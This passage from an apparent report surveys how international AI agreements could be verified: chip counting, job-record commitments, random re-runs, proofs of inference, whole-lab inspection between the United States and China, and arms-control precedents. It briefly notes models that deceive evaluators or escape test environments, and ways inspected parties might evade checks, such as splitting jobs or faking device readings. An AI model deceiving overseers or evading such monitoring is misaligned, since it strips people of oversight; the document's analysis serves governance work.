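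How the members were chosen still mattered. If the IRA and the unionists had each nominated half of the decommissioning commission, doubts about the missing inventory would probably have led to two conflicting reports in 2005. If de Chastelain and his colleagues had gone to Uiju in 1953, the base commander could still have refused to show them his flight records, but they could have agreed to report his refusal.

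## Checking training runs through chips and data centres

The inspectors in Korea and Northern Ireland could count only what the parties chose to show them. Outsiders who want to check AI training are in a better position, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and few companies make them. Several research groups have proposed compute accounting, in which a verifier finds out how many chips a company or state has, works out how much computing they could have done, and checks that permitted work accounts for nearly all of it. In principle the verifier can do this without reading the developer's code, training data or model weights, but most of the tools needed to do it against a determined state do not exist yet.

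### How many chips a large run needs

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10^26 operations (FLOP) or more. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second performs about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days (4 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 seconds), so a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days needs about 32,000 chips. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a verifier who used the manufacturer's top speed would underestimate the number of chips needed.

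A developer willing to wait a year would need only about 7,900 chips. The total is about 69 million chip-hours in both cases, so the verifier has to know both how many chips there were and how long they were available.

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. They add that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical, since frontier developers were already near that scale in early 2025. This higher threshold would exempt universities and small companies, but it would also exempt the run in this example.

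### Finding the chips

Compute accounting begins with a declaration of every data centre, its operator, and the number and type of its chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who would visit each site, count the chips and set up cameras to show that none leave. The *Summary* of that work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says inspectors could start almost immediately with current technology. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, so it has an interest in showing that governments could enforce a halt. Still, counting chips is not technically hard, and the difficulty is persuading a government to let the inspectors in.

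Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it messages and timing its replies. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 km away, because light covers only 3,000 km in that time and the signal has to travel both ways. This would reveal the chip's region but not its building. However, the chip has to sign its replies with a secret key, and current chips do not protect such keys well enough against a state. Remote location checks are therefore still only a design, at least for agreements between rivals.

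Declarations and cameras cover only declared sites. States can already look for undeclared sites using satellite images and records of power use. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, 32,000 chips draw 48 megawatts, which requires a substantial grid connection or power plant. But satellite images cannot show what the machines in a building are doing, and Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to stronger methods.

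Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a training run over several sites. Seven data centres with 5,000 chips each could carry out the run in the example, and none would stand out. Tracking works best for chips that factories have not made yet. For chips already in use, the verifier still depends on the owner's first declaration, as inspectors did in Iraq.

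### Checking what the chips did

Once the verifier knows where the chips are, it has to learn what they were used for. The data centre's operator would record each job's code, data, starting checkpoint, result and number of chip-hours. It would then give the verifier a cryptographic commitment to each record, which is a short string computed from the record that does not reveal its contents but no longer matches if anyone changes the record. The operator could not then rewrite a record undetected after learning which ones the verifier wants to see.

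Commitments are a mature technology, and an AI company could start using them now. If OpenAI had handed over daily commitments to its job records in August 2026, an assessor who arrived in November could have confirmed that nobody had since altered the records of its two-week pause. The assessor would still have had to check whether the original records were true and complete.

A verifier can test whether a training record is true by rerunning part of the job. The verifier takes a starting checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Repeating a whole training run would take too much compute, so the verifier tests a random sample of records.

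Suppose all the records describe equal amounts of computing and 5% of them are false. If a verifier checks 45 records at random, the chance that all 45 are true is 0.95^45, or about 10%, so the verifier has about a 90% chance of finding at least one false record.

| Share of records that are false | Chance that 45 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | Almost 100% | 6 |
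| 5% | 90% | 45 |
| 1% | 36% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 4% | About 2,300 |

The first row shows the banned run in a data centre with 100,000 chips. The run would use 32% of the 216 million chip-hours those chips provide in 90 days. Random checks are therefore very good at exposing a large run inside a declared data centre, but poor at exposing a small one.

These checks also take little computing power. If each record covers an hour's work by 1,000 chips, re-running 45 of them takes 45,000 chip-hours, or about 0.02% of the data centre's work. A separate cluster of 1,000 similar chips could finish in 45 hours.

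The calculation assumes that the verifier recognises every false record it checks. If it recognises only half of them, the 90% chance falls to 68%. The verifier also has to keep a running total of the computing it cannot explain. In the example, 5% of the computing over 90 days is 10.8 million chip-hours. That is too little for the banned run, but the same amount left unexplained every 90 days would add up to enough in about 19 months.

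Honest re-runs do not always match the original either, because a chip that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different result. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers in May, reports that Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that overcomes this problem for inference, the running of a finished model. Re-running is still a design for frontier training, and evidence about training, including how much computing a run used, was still a direction for future research. Baker and colleagues also list an unsolved problem, which is how to recognise code and data designed to pass a partial re-run.

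### A data centre that both sides trust

Whoever re-runs a training job has to handle its code, data and weights, so the owner will care a great deal about where this happens. In July 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, proposed a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. It would work as follows:

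1. The inspected party does its computing in its own data centre, where hardware that both sides have examined produces commitments to the code, data and weights.
2. The verifier receives the commitments, and the neutral data centre receives the data in encrypted form.
3. Software in the neutral data centre confirms that the data match the commitments.
4. The verifier's tests run on the data, and only the results leave the building.

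The verifier can keep its tests secret, so the inspected party cannot prepare for them. The inspected party never shows the verifier its model.

There are two ways to produce the commitments. One uses confidential computing, a set of features in some leading chips that keep data encrypted and let an outsider confirm which software is running. The other uses new networking hardware that produces commitments to all the traffic in the data centre. A state could use both, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the whole check.

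Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed that the problem would be hard. They supposed that developers can train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency in the future, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve. They also supposed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover this work too.

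These assumptions are pessimistic about technology and secrecy, but the scheme still requires extensive cooperation. Each side would have to let the other inspect the hardware in its data centres and then monitor it continuously. According to the report, AI computing will remain largely unverifiable unless governments have the political will to build such a system.

According to the report, states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Even then, they might be unable to verify arrangements for detecting AI emergencies, and could check rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent. Devices outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New security features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and the new chips would then have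 to replace a meaningful share of the old ones.

The estimate of several months applies to devices, not the whole scheme. The neutral data centre is only a design so far, and Scher and Thiergart consider a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order". The report lists a roadmap for it among the work researchers still have to do, and calls for more research on the cost and difficulty of the networking hardware.

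### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues ask what a verifier would have to establish to be sure that nobody has broken a rule on large-scale AI. They arrive at four claims:

- The declared models and outputs came from the declared work.
- They have the properties that the rule requires.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

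A cheater will target the claim the verifier checks least well, so perfecting one check while neglecting another achieves little. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of evidence, each of which could test all four claims on its own once fully built.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | The parties must trust whoever makes the chips | Basic features on sale; their use for verification is a design |
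| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, and software compares it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips | Design |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, and the verifier compares it with the declared jobs | Readings are coarse | Early experiments |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Few people may know | Usable now |
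| Interviews | Inconsistent answers reveal violations | People may lie well | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect their own evidence | Other countries cannot easily check it | Usable now |

With several layers, one can catch what another misses. If each of the six had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and they failed independently, at least one would detect it 98% of the time (1 − 0.5^6). Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but some are probably less independent than that. Employees loyal enough to deceive an interviewer are also unlikely to become whistleblowers. The network taps and the sensors both depend on a trusted cluster to analyse their data, so both layers would become less effective if either side stopped trusting the cluster.

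The choice between features inside the chips and devices outside them is partly political. Logs from inside a chip could have the smallest margin of error. But an advanced chip is among the most complex objects people make, and Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it. A government might therefore reasonably suspect that a rival's chips do more than they should. Network taps and meters can use older, simpler parts, which the two sides could examine or even manufacture together.

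Listening equipment was reportedly hidden in UNSCOM's camera system, so both sides have reason to insist on such an examination. A network tap would be an even more tempting place to hide spying equipment, because model weights and training data may pass through it.

Some proposed devices could also disable a chip if it were used to break the rules. This would make enforcement immediate, but it would give whoever controls the device power over another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

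### More access in place of missing technology

Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view of the technology in November 2024, finding that most of the methods they examined were not ready and needed years of research. Their main argument is that physical access can often make up for this. For example, inspectors with cameras can confirm where chips are, even though chips cannot yet reliably report their own location.

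Access also makes simple measurements more informative. A verifier who sees only a data centre's power use will struggle to tell training from other work, especially if the operator wants to mislead it. If the operator temporarily lets the verifier see the code of some sample jobs, the verifier can learn what pattern of power use each kind of work produces. Afterwards it can monitor power use without seeing any code.

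Another proposal is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group can still answer customers' questions, because text needs little bandwidth. The banned training run of 10^26 operations would need about 250 of these groups, and they would have to keep exchanging updates to the model's weights over the slow links. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one update is two terabytes.

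These limits would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring, and the verifier would not have to see any code. They are probably the most promising method over the next few years for stopping large pre-training runs while letting AI services continue. But they would become less effective if developers learned to train with less communication between sites, as Harack and colleagues assume they will.

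Scher and Thiergart also favour attaching a secure processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, which a verifier would compare with the declared work. They estimated that one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. In May 2026, 18 months after that estimate, Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were still hiring people to develop prototype verification systems. The estimate may still have been sound, since nobody seems to have made the effort it assumed.

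Conversely, better technology would let a government accept less intrusive visits, which matters because human inspectors inside a laboratory see far more than they need to check compliance. A domestic regulator could manage with weaker tools than a treaty requires. MIRI notes that companies are usually less willing than hostile states to break the law, so job logs, commitments and a few re-runs might be enough for a regulator that can punish false statements.

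### What researchers had built by late 2026

The most developed demonstration of 2026 concerns inference. On 2 November Anthropic released FlashProve, a program that proves, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers at the universities EPFL and MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements", which would limit the speed of AI development.

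The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. The provider then attaches a proof of about 19 megabytes to a reply, which the recipient can check in 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

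The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. On one high-end chip, it produced proofs for about 110 tokens (units of text) a second. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

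Proofs still take a lot of computing. FlashProve needed 72 to 94 times as much chip time as ordinary software that processed the same text. A provider could hardly prove every reply, but proving one in a thousand would add only about 7% to 9% to its chip time. If those replies were chosen at random, they would serve as a check on the others, as with re-runs.

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, much less than a typical conversation. It also covers only a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token. Commercial services usually work differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched that version's choices at every position. A provider would therefore have to change how it runs its models or accept a looser check. Anthropic has not announced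 plans to use FlashProve in its own services.

Anthropic is also a company that outsiders might want to inspect, so a verifier should not simply trust its software. Anthropic has published the code and formal proofs of the method's security, which makes the software easier to check independently. The proofs do not cover the fast checking program intended for daily use, but that program gave the same results as a slower, formally verified one on every test.

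FlashProve's main limitation for verifying training is that it proves only inference. It could support a claim that certain chips were serving customers, but it cannot show that those chips did nothing else. It is more directly useful for release decisions, because evaluators could use it to confirm that the public receives the model they tested.

Other researchers are making such proofs faster. Sable, a system from November 2026, is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than an older system called zkLLM, although *Sable* (2026) attributes part of the difference to faster hardware. Sable does not hide the model's weights, so a company could not yet use it to prove anything to a rival.

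Proofs about training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a certificate for the outcome of a training run. Some earlier systems had to prove each training step separately. This one evaluates the model once, so certifying a long run takes no more work than certifying a short one. For the same reason, the certificate would not show a verifier how much computing the run had used, which is the figure a ban on large runs depends on. The benchmarks also used synthetic inputs. Researchers at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed proofs of the amount of training compute at the May workshop.

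Confidential computing is already on the market, and companies have their own reasons to improve it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, for example, is about protecting model weights and users' data. But *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current versions are generally unsuitable for large-scale training, or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. They also give limited protection against someone with physical access to the chips, which the owner of a data centre always has.

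Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp presented early measurements of AI chips' power use at the workshop, aiming to identify broad types of work without exposing secrets. No complete system combines such parts. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* offers a first high-level plan, which its author hopes critics will improve on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the United States to speed up the development of verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can reach agreements. They have doubts about slowing AI down but argue that their preferred way of doing so will be impossible without preparation now.

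### What chips cannot show

Even a perfect account of every chip would leave out much of what people want to know about AI development. For example, it could show to the minute when a pause happened, but verifiers would need documents and witnesses to learn why.

Counting chips also misses progress that comes from better methods. If a new technique achieves the same result with a tenth of the compute, the run that needed 32,000 chips needs only 3,200. A verifier who only counted chips would probably have missed the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, since METR did not attribute it to faster growth in training compute.

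States could lower the limit as methods improve, but that would bring more organisations under inspection. Baker and colleagues warn that checks on small-scale computing would have to be more precise and might extend to consumer hardware. They see some benefit in leaving small-scale work alone, because doing so restrains governments from monitoring everyone who owns a powerful computer.

Some of the most important development decisions, however, involve relatively little computing. At the rate used above, the million chip-hours missing from the accounts of Tarn, the invented company, come to about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, or 1.4% of the banned run. Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10^26 operations would not notice them, even if Tarn had used them all for the training it claimed to have paused.

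Internal use is even harder to assess by monitoring chips. If a company lets AI agents take over its research, the chips run a finished model, much as they do when customers ask it questions. A network tap or a log inside the chip might show which model was running and how heavily it was used. Someone would have to read the agents' output to find out whether they were writing the next model's training code or answering routine email.

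## Proposals for inspection between the United States and China

Counting chips reveals little about what AI agents are working on, so some researchers want to send inspectors into AI companies instead. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each government could send its own inspectors into the other country's laboratories, known as party-on-party inspection, or both could admit inspectors from a neutral international agency. Neither arrangement exists for AI. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold talks and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the US treasury secretary, their presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

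On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). The letter asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. The signatories assumed that the tools did not yet exist, but the AI Frontiers commentary, published a week later, argues that human inspectors could do the job with existing technology.

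### Inspectors inside the rival's laboratories

Whole-lab inspection grew out of a suggestion by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. American inspectors would work on site at China's leading AI companies and data centres, and Chinese inspectors would do the same in the United States. They could question staff, examine hardware, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but they could not change anything. They would see nearly everything, whereas METR's six evaluators at Anthropic see roughly what the company's risk assessment teams see.

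According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of their experiments. If so, inspectors would mainly need permission to read these records. They could then check several kinds of decisions that counting chips would reveal little about.

| Possible rule | What inspectors would examine | Weak point |
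|---|---|---|
| AI systems may not do AI research on their own | The jobs that use the most compute, how long agents work unattended, and how much compute goes to internal use | A company could split the work into many small jobs |
| Only people may start training runs or approve releases | Permissions and approval records | A person may approve whatever an agent proposes |
| Post-training may not make a model much more capable | Test scores before and after, and the subjects the training data cover | Someone has to decide how much is too much |
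| Certain data centres may only run finished models | Hardware and job records | Reinforcement learning also consists largely of running a model |

The limit on post-training is the most ambitious of these. Inspectors could block a model whose abilities had risen too far, while allowing training that made models safer or helped in approved fields such as medicine. They would therefore have to judge scientific progress. Even with good access, METR produced estimates of Anthropic's acceleration that varied widely by method. American and Chinese inspectors would often have reason to prefer opposite ends of such a range.

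Inspectors would also have far too many records to read. AI Frontiers suggests that they could direct the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search the records for violations. Investigators of the Hugging Face breach used AI agents in a similar way and found that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. A company's own agents would be an especially poor choice, because the company could have trained them to overlook violations.

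Whole-lab inspection has an advantage over monitoring chips alone. Sceptics of a slowdown point out that a state could fake a monitoring device's readings, for example by extracting its secret keys or using a laser to change data on a chip. Inspectors who read the code and talk to the engineers depend much less on such devices. To deceive them, a company would have to keep its messages, job logs and staff's accounts consistent with a false story for months.

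### How much secrecy would be lost

AI Frontiers accepts that inspectors would see trade secrets but argues that this would change little, because states can already steal them. Employees move between companies, publish research and describe breakthroughs on internal chat. A foreign government could bribe or coerce an insider, break into a network or plant spyware in hardware before it reaches the data centre. A country that raced ahead would probably lose its secrets to its rival anyway.

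Secrets probably leak this easily in some cases, but theft is slow and uncertain, and a thief rarely knows what he has missed. An inspector allowed to read every code repository would get the complete, current code. If spies could already obtain that much, each government would also know whether the other was keeping an agreement and would hardly need inspectors. The proposal makes sense only if inspectors learn considerably more than spies do, in which case the inspected company also reveals more.

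Protecting the finished models is a separate problem. Inspectors could check most of the rules in the table without copying a model's weights, and a company could keep the weights on machines that inspectors cannot log in to. But physical access to a data centre would still give them chances to plant a device, as American agencies reportedly did with UNSCOM's cameras in Iraq. Companies would therefore have to escort inspectors near the hardware, which would limit how freely they could move around.

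The AI Frontiers commentary also suggests that if either country refused inspection or later withdrew from it, the other could still slow its AI development through sabotage, by poisoning its training data, attacking its chips or disrupting its suppliers. An inspector who had spent a year inside the company would know where sabotage would do the most damage. Iran fears that information from inspectors could help the United States choose targets, and an AI company would have more reason for the same fear if its inspectors worked for the potential attacker.

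Military work makes full access harder still. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. No American government is likely to let Chinese officials read everything those companies write about this work, and China would presumably protect its own military work in the same way. The two countries could use managed access to shield military projects, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the same AI model can have both military and civilian uses, so a company could hide a forbidden training run by labelling it defence work.

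The last objection concerns undeclared projects. AI Frontiers proposes that both governments obtain production and sales records from the main chipmakers, compare them with the chips in declared data centres, and check further using satellite images and electricity data. Like other proposals for tracking chips, this works better for new chips than for those already sold. China also makes some of its own chips, so its government would have to share its factories' records with the Americans. Inspectors inside the known companies might notice engineers leaving for an unnamed project, which sales records would not show.

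The claim that little secrecy would be lost is the weakest part of the proposal. Advocates could defend the proposal better by arguing that the loss is worth accepting, as they do when they describe the dangers of an uncontrolled race.

### The factory gates of the INF Treaty

AI Frontiers cites as a precedent the decades in which American and Russian inspectors entered each other's military bases and counted warheads. These inspections began under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and monitored what left through the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at the Hercules plant in Utah, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari.

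The Americans needed a permanent presence because Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile. Its first stage looked much like that of the SS-20, which the treaty banned. Inspectors could measure vehicles and containers large enough to hold an SS-20 and look inside some of them, which let them confirm that no banned missile was leaving. They had no right to enter the factory, so they did not learn how the Soviets built the permitted missiles.

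Whole-lab inspection would go much further, since it would put the inspectors in the design office with access to the engineers' messages. A meter on a data centre's power supply, or on the data passing in and out, would be closer to the gate at Votkinsk. It would reveal less than the gate did, because an employee could carry a model's weights out on a few storage drives, while a large missile can hardly leave a factory except by road or rail.

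The INF Treaty negotiations also suggest that governments are less willing to accept intrusive inspection when it applies to them. The United States had demanded the right to inspect any suspected site at short notice, known as "anywhere, anytime" inspection. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted the principle and insisted that it cover American sites too. American intelligence agencies, military planners and arms manufacturers then had to consider the prospect of Soviet inspections at their own facilities, and that August the United States dropped the demand. The final treaty limited inspections to listed sites.

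American officials also had a technical argument. The two sides had by then agreed to eliminate this whole class of missiles instead of keeping a limited number, so a single missile found anywhere would prove a violation. This made weaker inspections easier to defend, but it does not explain why the United States dropped its demand for stronger ones only after Moscow accepted them. If China accepted whole-lab inspection, the United States might hesitate again, because the country with the leading AI companies has the most to lose from opening them to inspectors.

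The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019. Other treaties, START and then New START, provided for inspections of long-range nuclear weapons. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host could keep covered.

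New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

AI Frontiers is right that these inspections survived severe strain, including the collapse of the Soviet Union. But they lasted only as long as both governments wanted them, and no outside body had the authority to continue them. After the inspections ended, each side could still count the other's missile silos by satellite. Satellites would be a poorer substitute for inspections under an AI agreement, because they cannot show what a data centre is computing.

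### A council led by two powers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes a worldwide agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than people at every intellectual task. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks on compliance.

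The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce the research ban, since research on better algorithms may need few chips.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the maximum. About 320 chips as fast as those in the earlier example could reach the maximum in 90 days, and three or four could reach the level that requires approval. The unexplained million chip-hours at Tarn, the invented company, would also exceed the maximum. Scher and colleagues therefore want to gather AI chips into monitored facilities, which would be a much larger task than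 watching a few big data centres.

The proposed body would be less neutral than the OPCW tries to be. Alongside the body's own inspections, the draft supports separate American and Chinese efforts to check each other's compliance, which suits two governments that trust their own people most. But if the Executive Council needed both founding members to agree, either could block a finding against itself, much as each pair of countries could in Korea.

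Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information through verification. They think the danger of human extinction justifies this, but a reader who considers that danger remote will probably disagree. They also explain why an agreement between two countries would not be enough. By their estimate, if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused, companies elsewhere might catch up within a couple of years. Whole-lab inspection in only the two countries would not cover those companies either.

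### A network that could order a pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would allow more development to continue. A developer that exceeded a set amount of training compute would have to pass audits of its models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. None of the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI has the power to pause development.

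The proposal's weakness is the evidence the network would have to act on. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests of AI models are immature, and quote the British institute's view that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. Much would therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof. The network might have to stop nearly every frontier project if developers had to prove their models safe, but might stop very few if it had to prove them dangerous. Researchers disagree about who should bear that burden. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, while Luca Righetti wants tests clear enough to persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous.

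The network would also consist of national bodies. Scholefield and colleagues listed institutes in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but none in China. The Chinese government would hardly regard that group as neutral. Even if a Chinese institute joined, the treaty would need a rule on whether an institute could take part in decisions about companies from its own country.

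Proposals also differ on when oversight should begin. The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Some proposals would allow the most powerful models only in a joint international laboratory. That could simplify inspection, because any other laboratory training such a model would be breaking the rules. However, the governments would have to agree to share their most valuable technology.

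### An "IAEA for AI"

Sam Altman of OpenAI and others have suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for an AI agency. Wasil notes that the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons employ specialists from many countries who can give governments detailed technical information during a crisis. The IAEA also runs an emergency centre that passes on information after a nuclear accident. An AI agency could do the same after an incident like the Hugging Face breach, even if member states never gave it the right to inspect a laboratory.

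Wasil has doubts about political support and enforcement. Governments founded the IAEA after the atomic bombs of 1945 had shown what nuclear weapons could do, but experts still disagree about whether, when and how AI might cause a comparable disaster. On enforcement, after the OPCW's members suspended Syria's rights, Russia, which supported Syria, blocked tougher action in the UN Security Council.

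This second problem would be worse for AI, because the United States and China both have vetoes on the Security Council. An agency that found either of them in breach could do little more than report it. The report might still matter, since it would give the other country a reason to leave the agreement and third countries a basis for choosing sides.

Wasil thinks an agreement can be useful without lasting forever. He imagines it might last 10, 30 or 50 years while researchers learn how to control advanced AI. By that standard, the American and Soviet inspections succeeded even though they ended, provided that people used the time well.

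### Which kind of inspector treaties have used

Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer some evidence on the choice between the two designs. After a research event in April 2026, they published an analysis of 99 arrangements for checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, using data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University.

Treaties between two parties had the parties inspect each other 95% of the time and used inspectors from an institution 4.9% of the time. Treaties among several parties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time. One reason is that mutual inspection requires many more teams as countries are added. Two countries need two teams, but ten need 90 (10 × 9). An agency's findings are also harder to dismiss as one government's propaganda.

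These figures show what governments chose rather than what worked best. The tenfold difference is also imprecise, because the 4.9% can represent fewer than five arrangements in a collection of 99. Most two-party treaties came from the rivalry between Washington and Moscow, and neither had much reason to let an outsider judge its nuclear weapons. The United States and China would probably feel the same, at least at first.

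Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as party-on-party inspectors did. That counts in favour of an agency, because checking a promise to pause training requires continuous monitoring. However, all ten clauses that protected a country's right to watch from afar, for instance by satellite, appeared in two-party treaties. They would like a wider AI treaty to include such a clause.

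Under one proposal, a new agency would run a global monitoring network to track power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others when the data looked suspicious. Certain anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government would have to accuse another. This addresses the reluctance that has left the challenge inspections of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) unused. Automatic triggers would also produce false alarms, and a country could learn the threshold for an inspection and stay just below it.

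Any agency would find it hard to recruit and keep inspectors. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The agency would also have to revise its inspection methods constantly, because AI changes much faster than chemical weapons do. A government with a large intelligence budget could manage both problems more easily than an agency, which is a practical argument for party-on-party inspection.

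### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After President Trump met President Xi in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. It also announced a channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

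Outlining American aims in a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected.

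Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the summit included this agreement.

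None of these arrangements provides verification. In the dialogue, each government chooses what to tell the other. A government that receives no warning through the incident channel cannot tell whether nothing happened or the other government failed to report it. The understanding on military decisions has no text that could be compared with what the armed forces do, and checking it would require access to some of the most secret systems either country has.

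China has expressed concern about AI's risks but has not supported a slowdown. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither goal requires a slowdown. Official Chinese guidance also names some of the dangers that worry American companies, including models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments.

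However, the guidance is not binding. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology interviewed in The Indian Express's *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, says Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. But Chinese rules give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model. Under whole-lab inspection, Beijing would have to grant American officials access that it does not guarantee to independent evaluators at home. American law does not guarantee such access either, and METR has access to Anthropic by agreement.

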